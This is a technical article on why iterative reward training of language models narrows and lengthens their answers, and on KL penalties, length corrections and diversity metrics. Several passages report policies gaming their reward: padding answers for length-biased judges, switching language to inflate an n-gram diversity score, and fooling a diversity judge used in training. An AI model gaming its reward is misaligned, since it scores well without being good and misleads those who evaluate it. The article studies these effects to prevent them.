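# Preventing loss of diversity and length gaming in iterative reward training: KL penalties, length normalisation and diversity penalties

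## How repeated training on a reward narrows and lengthens a model's answers

Iterative reward training is a family of methods for refining a language model after its initial training on text. In each round, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the rest less likely. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round. Developers use these methods to train models to follow instructions, hold conversations and solve mathematics and programming problems.

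Repeated training on a reward has two well-known side effects. Answers to the same prompt become more alike, which researchers call homogenisation, mode collapse or diversity collapse. Where the score comes from human or machine judgement, answers also tend to get longer, often by more than any gain in quality would explain. Developers commonly respond with a KL penalty, which penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself, along with corrections for length and penalties or bonuses based on diversity. Researchers still disagree about how well the KL penalty works alone when training goes on for many rounds.

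### Policies, rewards and the distance between policies

In reward training, a language model is called a *policy*. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 make a response with probability 0.36. For example, given the prompt "Name a prime number between 10 and 20", the starting model might answer 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19 with probability 0.2 each. All but 15 are correct.

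A *reward* is a number attached to a response. Here it is a *verifiable reward*, because an automatic check can give 1 for a prime and 0 for anything else. The starting policy's expected reward is 0.8. Essays and advice have no such check, so developers optimise a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the quality they want. It usually comes from a reward model, a network fitted to human comparisons, or from a language model acting as judge. If a judge gives 4 points to a short answer and 5 to the same answer padded with repetition, the proxy reward increases but the quality does not.

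Now suppose training moves the policy to 0.6 for the answer 11 and 0.1 for each of the other four. Expected reward rises to 0.9. *Entropy*, defined as $H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \pi(y \mid x)$, measures how widely the policy spreads its probability, and it falls from 1.61 to 1.23 (in natural logarithms). The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats entropy collapse as a way to diagnose diversity collapse. However, entropy can also fall without the loss of any correct answers. A policy that dropped only 15 and gave each prime 0.25 would have an entropy of 1.39, which is still lower than the starting model's.

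*KL divergence* measures how far one policy has moved from another. The usual point of comparison is a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of a model, in most cases the starting one:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

For the trained policy in the example, this comes to 0.38. The formula is called reverse KL and averages over the policy's own responses. Forward KL averages over the reference's responses and gives 0.33 here. Both are zero when the two policies are identical. A KL penalty subtracts the reverse KL, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$, from the expected reward, so training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the trained policy scores 0.9 minus 0.038, or about 0.86.

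### Four forms of the loop

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to score higher under that model. Developers normally fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that response $y_0$ beats $y_1$ as $1/(1 + \exp(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)))$, where $R(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. A one-point lead means a 73% chance of winning. With optimisation, the policy soon produces responses unlike any in the comparison data, and the reward model's scores for these are unreliable. In iterated RLHF, developers therefore collect new comparisons of the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model and optimise again.

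Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds on a 410-million-parameter model, using a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. Overoptimisation, meaning a gain in proxy reward without a matching gain in gold reward, shrank from round to round but never disappeared. They also warn that if each round starts from the previous round's policy, the policy may run out of entropy, leaving later rounds with nothing to optimise.

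Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The *implicit reward* of a response is $v = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is its probability under the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference. If the two responses have implicit rewards $v_w$ and $v_l$, the loss is

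$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(v_w - v_l)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards are 0.07 and −0.07, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

Iterative DPO builds new preference pairs from the model's own samples. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), each round draws several responses per prompt, ranks them by implicit reward, pairs the highest with the lowest and runs DPO again, using the previous round's policy as the new reference. Other versions rank the responses with an external reward model that stays fixed throughout.

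In self-rewarding training, the policy ranks its own answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four candidates per prompt and grade each one three times out of 5. The candidates with the highest and lowest average grades became a DPO pair. A later variant, meta-rewarding, also trains the model's ability to judge by having it grade its own gradings. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), this is done because the policy is more likely to exploit a judge's errors if the judge stops improving.

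*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version of such a loop and shows how it can directly narrow a policy. The reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy, which is also the reference for the KL penalty. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy for each round squares every current probability and rescales the results to sum to one. An answer that starts at 0.6, with a single rival at 0.4, rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 over three rounds. Fu and colleagues attribute the success of self-rewarding to this growing confidence, which is a gain if the most likely answer is also the best. If the rival was equally good, the policy loses diversity despite the KL penalty.

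The remaining form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which dominates training for mathematics and code. Rounds are short here, one batch of samples and an update, and a run strings together hundreds or thousands of them. The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws $K$ responses to a prompt, collects their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, and gives each response an *advantage*:

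$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If six of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The update raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to its advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can go. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

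### How one correct answer displaces the others

A reward of 0 or 1 gives every correct answer the same value. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that any policy that puts all its probability on correct answers therefore maximises expected reward. If the prompt asks for a prime between 10 and 20, a policy that always answers 11 scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over all four primes. The narrowing comes from sampling rather than from the objective.

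Suppose that chance has given 11 a small lead, so that the policy stands at 0.3 for 11, 0.2 for each of the other primes and 0.1 for 15. In a group of 16 samples, 11 turns up 4.8 times on average and 13 turns up 3.2 times. Each correct sample carries the same advantage, so the update pushes 11 upward half as hard again as it pushes 13. An equal push on their logits (the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities) would have left the ratio between the two answers unchanged, but an unequal one widens it. The next group contains more 11s, and the gap in reinforcement grows with the gap in probability. For two correct answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, Lochab and colleagues derive the expected change per update:

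$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}\right] = \eta\, A^{+} K \left(\pi(y_1 \mid x) - \pi(y_2 \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the effective learning rate and $A^{+}$ is the advantage that all correct responses share. The right-hand side is positive whenever $y_1$ leads. Starting with equal probabilities does not prevent collapse, because the counts in a finite group are rarely equal. In a toy environment with three correct outputs, GRPO started from a uniform policy and still collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them.

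Meanwhile, the losing answers stop appearing in the samples. An answer with probability $\pi$ appears at least once among $K$ samples with probability $1 - (1-\pi)^K$. For groups of 16, that is 97% at a probability of 0.2, 15% at 0.01 and under 2% at 0.001. An answer that does not appear gets no direct update, and it loses probability as the others gain. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) shows that the expected size of the gradient on a rare answer's logit is at most $2B\pi(1-\pi)$, where $B$ is the largest possible advantage. This bound goes to zero with $\pi$, so training becomes less able to bring an answer back as the answer gets rarer.

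Sampling noise is not even necessary. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, removed it by studying a policy that follows the exact gradient of expected reward in continuous time. For outcomes $i$ and $j$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. When the two rewards are equal, the right-hand side becomes $a(p_i - p_j)$, and the leader pulls away for no reason except that it leads. They illustrate the point on a grid with two goals of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both goals early in training, yet ended with nearly all its samples at the goal with 35 paths, in spite of an entropy bonus. One would expect a similar head start for a solution that a language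 model can phrase in many ways.

d'Aliberti and colleagues carry the analysis over to *solution modes*, classes of responses that an automatic checker counts as the same answer or the same approach. They show that two other algorithms, MaxRL and a GRPO variant without the division by $\sigma_R$, have expected updates that point in the same direction and differ only in size. In this idealised setting a correct mode that starts ahead ends with all the probability under either algorithm, and their measurements on trained models mostly agree.

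Sinha and colleagues call this collapse "inevitable", which is too strong. They describe the leader's growth as exponential, but with a 0-or-1 reward the factor $a$ for a correct answer equals one minus the policy's accuracy, so the drift slows as accuracy approaches 100%. The drift slows less under GRPO, which divides by $\sigma_R$. With 15 of 16 responses correct, a correct response has an advantage of 0.26, compared with 0.06 without the division.

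The more serious reservation is that a KL penalty changes the objective, whereas Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation so long as the objective remains expected return. In the prime-number example with $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that always answers 11 scores 0.84 and one that spreads its answers evenly over the four primes scores 0.98, though both score 1 on expected reward alone. The ModeBench analysis also assumes there is no KL penalty. The winner-takes-all theorems therefore describe training with nothing to counteract the narrowing, and they do not establish how strong a penalty would need to be to prevent it.

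Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, include the KL penalty in their analysis and find two biases. The first occurs even if the reward estimate covers every correct response. The optimal policy then multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by the same factor, so likely responses gain more in absolute terms, but the ratios between correct responses stay the same. The second bias changes those ratios. Training uses only the rewards of sampled responses, so it treats a correct response that was never sampled as having a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of a sampled correct response rises by a factor of about 7.4 relative to an equally likely correct response that was not sampled, and likely responses are sampled more often. In this account, finite sampling can narrow a policy even at the exact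 optimum of a KL-penalised objective.

All these models treat each answer, or each mode, as a separate quantity, but in a real network every update changes shared parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) examined this coupling in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. To a first approximation, reinforcing one response changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of their gradients. Among correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, this product was much larger for pairs that used the same method than for pairs that used different methods, for which it was weak or negative. The probabilities of answers that use the same method therefore tend to rise and fall together, which makes the mode a sensible unit of analysis.

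Huang and colleagues found that accuracy can suffer as well as variety. In long runs with five training recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty, accuracy rose for a time and then dropped abruptly. GRPO is at risk partly because it learns from differences in reward within a group of responses, and near-identical responses tend to earn identical rewards and hence zero advantages. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, reports that a higher sampling temperature, which makes the samples more random, only delayed the decline in entropy.

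Methods that train on preference pairs, such as DPO, also depend on sampled responses. If no candidate in a round uses a particular type of solution, that round's training pairs contain no example of it, either as a preferred or a rejected response.

### How answers grow longer

Length growth follows a similar cycle, but selection makes answers longer only if the scorer tends to give longer answers higher scores. Homogenisation can begin even among answers with equal rewards.

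Scorers that favour longer answers are common. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), longer responses are over-represented among the preferred examples in human preference data, and reward models trained on that data learn to use length as a stand-in for quality. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an evaluation of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions and 3 places better in six-turn conversations. The comparison held the question and the judge fixed and adjusted for which model wrote the answer. It could not separate padding from useful detail, so some of the advantage may be deserved.

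Repeated training then compounds any bias in the scores. Suppose a model writes long and short answers equally often, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.5. The share of long answers goes from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77% in three rounds. The answers themselves also get longer. Once the average length has risen, the next round's samples vary around the new average, and the longest of them, which tend to be preferred, are longer than was common in the round before. Chen and colleagues found a length bias in the first round of pairs that their model ranked by implicit reward, where the preferred response was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one. The human-oriented preference dataset UltraFeedback, on which the same model had trained, showed almost no such gap, so a scorer can favour length even when its training pairs are close to balanced.

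Several groups have recorded answers getting longer over successive rounds. The self-rewarding model's average answer length rose from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 over its three iterations. Human evaluators also preferred the later versions, so the added length was not all padding, though Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may account for some of the apparent gain. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran iterative DPO with a fixed external reward model, including one arm with no correction for length. In that arm, average answer length rose from 1,376 to about 5,600 by the third iteration, close to three times the length of GPT-4's answers. The resulting model won 57.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, but only 45.5% after a statistical adjustment for length, and its longest answers contained meaningless repetition.

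The effect can be much milder. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained two recent models for 1,000 steps on the score of a newer reward model, with no term for length. Responses grew by about a tenth, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens in one model and from 6,571 to 7,199 in the other. Scores for dialogue and creative writing rose steeply, while scores on a test of precise instruction-following fell. Responses can also lengthen without a biased scorer. An automatic check of a mathematical answer gives no reward for extra words, and when responses lengthen under such a reward, the way the loss weights tokens can be part of the cause.

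A model's answers become more alike and longer because the reward selects among the model's own samples. This differs from the "model collapse" of self-consuming loops, in which a model degrades by training on generated data without any selection. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from its reference, length normalisation changes how a response's token count affects its reward or loss, and a diversity term reduces the reinforcement a response receives when others in the batch resemble it.

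## Measuring diversity and length before and during training

To judge whether a KL penalty or any other correction works, a developer needs to measure the model before reward training begins. For this baseline, called round zero, the developer samples a fixed number of responses to each prompt in a fixed held-out set, then computes accuracy or reward, response lengths and several measures of diversity. The developer repeats the procedure after every round of training.

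Every measurement has to use exactly the same prompts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that five rewordings raised an embedding-based measure of diversity by 9.7% to 29.8% for responses pooled across models, with no change to the models. Median response length ranged from 0.74 to 3.01 times the baseline. Sampling temperature has to stay fixed too, because a higher temperature makes the same model's responses more varied.

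The choice of starting checkpoint also matters. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured diversity in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, which have public checkpoints from every stage of post-training. In the version trained to reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning on solutions from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's embedding diversity. DPO removed another 4%, and the final reinforcement-learning stage, which had no KL penalty, restored 4%. Anyone who compared only the base and final models would wrongly blame reinforcement learning for the loss.

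### One prompt or many

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, introduced a distinction between the diversity of responses to one prompt and the diversity of responses across prompts. Let $D$ be any measure that turns a set of responses into a number, and let $O_i$ be the set of $K$ responses to prompt $i$. Then

$$\text{per-input} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{across-input} = D\left(\{\text{first response in } O_i : i = 1, \dots, N\}\right)$$

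The measurements used 500 prompts with 16 responses each. Diversity within a prompt and diversity across prompts can change separately. A model with one stock answer for each prompt has no diversity within a prompt, but its answers to 500 different prompts still differ. A model that fits every answer into one of ten templates may look varied on a single prompt and repetitive over the whole set.

When Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise text, RLHF substantially reduced per-input diversity compared with the supervised model it started from. Across-input diversity fell less, and only on some measures. The training included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, which did not prevent the loss. They used the same coefficient throughout, so it is unclear how much diversity the penalty preserved.

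### Entropy and distance from the reference

Token entropy is the diversity measure that takes the least compute. It is the average entropy of the model's next-token probability distributions across all positions in a response. Training already computes these distributions, so a developer can plot token entropy at every step, and a steep fall is a useful early warning of lost diversity.

Entropy does not distinguish between uncertainty over two synonyms, two methods, or a right and a wrong answer. In the prime-number example, a policy that splits evenly over the four primes has an entropy of 1.39. So does a policy that answers 11 half the time and gives the other three primes and 15 a probability of one eighth each. The second policy is less accurate and gives 11 four times as often as any other prime. According to *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, supervised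 and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on token-level diversity and on the diversity of finished responses.

Entropy at each step can stay constant while the finished outputs become more alike. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in flow-matching models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps. At each step the model sets the mean of a Gaussian distribution and a preset schedule sets its variance. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so training cannot change the policy entropy. The images nevertheless became more alike during training, both in their pixels and in the features that the reward model extracts. Language models have no fixed variance and their entropy usually does fall, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

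KL divergence from the reference is no better as a measure of diversity. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. One policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and another always gives the first answer. Both have a reverse KL of 0.223, so a KL penalty deducts the same amount from each, although the first policy has become more diverse and the other no longer gives the second answer.

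Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, recorded token entropy and KL in real training runs. Their method modifies GRPO to give less weight to responses that the policy already produces often. On a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, token entropy fell from 0.605 to 0.164 with ReCo and to 0.041 with ordinary GRPO. The final KL values were on a similar scale, at 0.000013 with ReCo and 0.000032 with GRPO. However, Park and colleagues do not specify which policy the KL compares with. The values fluctuate without a trend and are above zero even at step 0, where a policy and its reference should be identical, so they may not measure distance from the starting model. The two-answer example supports the general point better.

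### Wording, meaning and method

N-gram measures are computed from the responses themselves. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, and Distinct-$n$ is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. Two copies of "the cat sat" contain six words, only three of them different, so Distinct-1 is 0.5. Self-BLEU rises as responses share more n-grams, so a higher score means less diversity.

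These measures depend on length. According to *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), longer texts inevitably reuse a finite vocabulary, so the share of unique n-grams falls even if the content stays varied. A common correction, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number one would expect from random draws:

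$$\text{EAD} = \frac{U}{V\left(1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right)}$$

Here $C$ is the total number of n-grams and $V$ is the number of possible ones. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) sets $V$ to the vocabulary size raised to the power $n$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and 8,000 tokens of text, the expected number of different single tokens is about 7,080, and the adjustment raises the score by 13%. For pairs of tokens, $V$ is over a billion, so the expected number is almost 8,000 and the adjustment has almost no effect. Real text also repeats common words far more often than random draws would, so if a model's answers get longer each round, it is better to compute the measure on equal amounts of text.

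Embedding measures are meant to capture differences in meaning. A separate network converts each response into a vector, and the diversity score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. This score can fall while n-gram diversity rises. On story-writing prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the stories became more alike even though their vocabulary became more varied. Length was not an obvious cause, since it did not systematically predict diversity across their 15 tasks. N-gram scores are also easy to inflate. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a policy trained with n-gram diversity as part of its reward often raised its score by switching to another language or commenting on the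 difficulty of the problem.

For mathematics, even embeddings may be too superficial. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether standard measures detect differences in how a model solves a problem. They counted two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differed meaningfully in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, such as coordinate versus classical geometry. Annotators gave each of 80 solution pairs two labels, which agreed 80% of the time.

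N-gram and embedding distances often contradicted these labels. Even when their approaches differ, correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the answer format, which hides the difference. Conversely, light paraphrasing was enough to push pairs with the same approach further apart than pairs with different approaches. In a larger test, the standard measures could usually tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but did much worse at telling two from three or three from four. They may therefore detect a complete collapse but miss much of the narrowing before it.

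A language model can instead judge which responses are really different. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) follows the NoveltyBench procedure for open-ended questions, which compares each new response with all the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach, and its decisions matched the human labels 85% of the time. By this measure, 16 correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model covered 2.30 approaches on average before training and 1.79 after GRPO. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76.

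Lee and colleagues also tested a training method that rewards textual variety. The method kept textual variety high by its own measure, but the smaller model's coverage fell to 1.52 approaches, lower than with plain GRPO. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

A judge is no longer a reliable measure of diversity once its output is part of the reward. In a further experiment, a smaller judge grouped solutions during training, and the policy earned a bonus for solutions in small groups. The number of approaches fell by 18% over the run as measured by that judge, but by 38% as measured by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. A developer who rewards diversity therefore needs at least one diversity measure that is not part of the reward.

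### Counting different correct answers

Where an automatic check exists, a developer can count successes directly. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. The usual estimate draws $n$ responses, of which $c$ turn out to be correct, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct responses out of 16, pass@8 is 0.77. At large $k$, pass@$k$ shows whether a model can still occasionally solve a problem, but eight copies of one correct answer score the same as eight different correct answers. Lee and colleagues found that GRPO training raised pass@32 on an olympiad benchmark from 60% to 64% even though it reduced the number of approaches.

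The obvious remedy is to count the different correct answers in $k$ samples. Let $P$ be the probability that a response is correct and $q_c$ the share of correct responses that belong to solution mode $c$. d'Aliberti and colleagues give the expected count as

$$\text{distinct@}k = \sum_c \left[1 - (1 - Pq_c)^k\right]$$

This count also rises with accuracy, so a model can improve on it while its correct answers become less varied. They therefore propose *pairwise correct-mode diversity* (PCMD), the chance that two correct responses belong to different modes:

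$$\text{PCMD} = 1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

A PCMD of 0 means every correct response uses the same mode, and an even split over $m$ modes gives $1 - 1/m$. The formula $1/(1 - \text{PCMD})$ gives the effective number of modes, which is the number of equally common modes that would have the same PCMD.

Suppose a problem has two correct modes. Before training, the model is right 30% of the time and splits its correct answers evenly between them. After training, it is right 90% of the time, but nine in ten of its correct answers use the first mode.

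| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Split between the two modes | 50/50 | 90/10 |
| Pass@8 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Expected distinct correct answers in 8 samples | 1.46 | 1.53 |
| PCMD | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Effective number of modes | 2.00 | 1.22 |

Before training, each of the two modes has a probability of 0.15 per sample and a 73% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples, so the expected number of modes is 1.46. After training, the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.09, so the first mode is almost certain to appear and the second has a 53% chance. The expected number rises to 1.53 because the model makes fewer mistakes. PCMD excludes mistakes and falls from $1 - (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.50$ to $1 - (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18$.

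The sample estimate of PCMD for a prompt is the fraction of pairs of correct responses that have different modes. If six of seven correct responses use one mode and the seventh uses another, 6 of the 21 pairs differ, for an estimate of 0.29. A prompt with fewer than two correct responses has no estimate. At 5% accuracy, only about 6% of prompts would produce at least two correct responses in eight samples, so a weak model's average comes mostly from its easiest prompts. After training, more prompts have an estimate, and the average can change for that reason alone. Comparing only prompts that have an estimate in both rounds avoids this.

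Measuring diversity can be informative even on prompts the model has not solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts how many different final answers a model gives, right or wrong. Models trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer different answers than the base model even on questions they had not yet solved, where a wider search would have been most useful. The paper attributes this to narrowing on solved questions that spreads to the others.

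PCMD does not suit every purpose. Someone who wants as many usable ideas as possible from a fixed number of samples cares about the total, which also depends on accuracy. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs as different if they produced different outputs. Preference-tuned models were less diverse among their valid programs, but scored higher on a combined measure of validity and diversity because many more of their programs ran. Not every loss of diversity is harmful. Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the fall in embedding diversity persisted among correct responses on an instruction-following test, but only 38% did on a programming test, where most of the lost diversity had been among incorrect responses.

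### What ModeBench found

PCMD requires a rule for deciding when two answers count as the same. d'Aliberti and colleagues built ModeBench, a benchmark of puzzles in which the program that checks an answer also identifies its mode. It has five domains, each with five difficulty levels, and each level has 384 training and 128 test problems. The last column below gives the average number of confirmed modes per test problem at the easiest level.

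| Domain | Task | Correct answers differ if | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | Complete a partial colouring | any vertex has a different colour | 6.3 |
| Countdown | Reach a target using given numbers | the calculation differs, ignoring order in sums and products | 4.5 |
| Python factors | Write a function that returns a factor of each of four numbers | it returns different factors | 229 |
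| MathIR | Solve an equation with steps from a menu | the intermediate equations differ | 5.0 |
| PantryPlan | Choose ingredients within dietary limits | the set of ingredients differs | 18.2 |

The experiments used GRPO and two related algorithms to train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, in every domain, with five random seeds for each combination of domain and algorithm. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. The largest change was in the Python domain, where the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way, but after training with one of the algorithms it did so for only 22. A separate sweep tested KL penalties of different strengths.

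Frontier models already gave answers that varied little. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 99.1% of questions correctly on the first three levels, with a mean diversity score (PCMD) of 0.232. The most diverse model with under 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of its prompts correctly. On the third level of graph colouring, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. More sampling did not help much. In the Python domain, 512 attempts at a problem found only one to four solutions out of several hundred.

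The comparison before and after training is good evidence that reward training narrows a small model on these puzzles. The frontier results are harder to interpret because there are no measurements of those models before reward training, so their narrowness could have arisen earlier. The training prompts also ask for an answer without an explanation, so ModeBench does not measure variety in reasoning. The definition of a mode also affects the results. When d'Aliberti and colleagues merged similar modes, most of their conclusions about training held, but the Python results changed more than the others.

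### Tracking length

The basic measurements of length are the mean and spread of token counts. The mean alone can mislead, since a model that writes 1,000 tokens every time has the same mean as one that alternates between 200 and 1,800. The median and the 10th and 90th percentiles distinguish these cases. The share of responses that hit the generation limit is also worth recording, because once many responses hit it, the mean stops rising even if the model would have written more.

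The correlation between reward and length is an early sign of whether training will favour longer answers. A developer should compute it separately for each prompt. Suppose a judge gives scores of 2 and 1 to answers of 50 and 60 tokens to a simple question, and scores of 5 and 4 to answers of 500 and 600 tokens to an essay question. The correlation over all four answers is 0.90, but the shorter answer to each question scores higher. GRPO compares responses only with others to the same prompt, so training on these scores would favour shorter answers. A positive correlation within prompts does not prove that the judge is biased, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail.

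Length-controlled win rates are designed to remove the effect of length from comparisons between models. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of instruction-following, uses a language model as a judge to choose between a model's answer and a baseline's. The raw win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins, and longer answers can raise it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

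The adjustment works less well for a model whose answers are nearly all long. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains that the regression needs both long and short responses from each model to estimate the effect of length, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. Iterative training can easily make nearly all of a model's answers long, as it did in the uncorrected DPO run by Liu, Zhou and colleagues. Estimating how such a model would do at equal length probably requires extrapolation.

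The length-controlled win rate can also be manipulated. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% depending only on the length specified in its instructions. A gain of a few points between rounds could therefore come from a change in length alone, so the length-controlled rate needs to appear beside the raw win rate and token counts.

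## How a KL penalty to a fixed reference works and what it aims at

A KL penalty changes which policy scores highest. When the reference policy is fixed, an exact formula gives this optimal policy and therefore how diverse it is. A training run may produce a less diverse policy.

### The best policy under the penalty

Let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$ to a single prompt. Writing out the KL divergence turns the penalised objective, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, into one sum:

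$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The values $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

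In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the single policy that maximises the penalised reward, which is why researchers call it the *target distribution*.

In the prime-number example, the reference gives each of the five answers a probability of 0.2. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the weight of each prime by $e$, about 2.72, and leaves the weight of 15 unchanged. After rescaling, each prime has a probability of 0.229 and 15 has 0.084. With $\beta = 0.5$, these probabilities are 0.242 and 0.033. With $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of 15 is about 1 in 88,000. The four primes are equally likely in all three cases.

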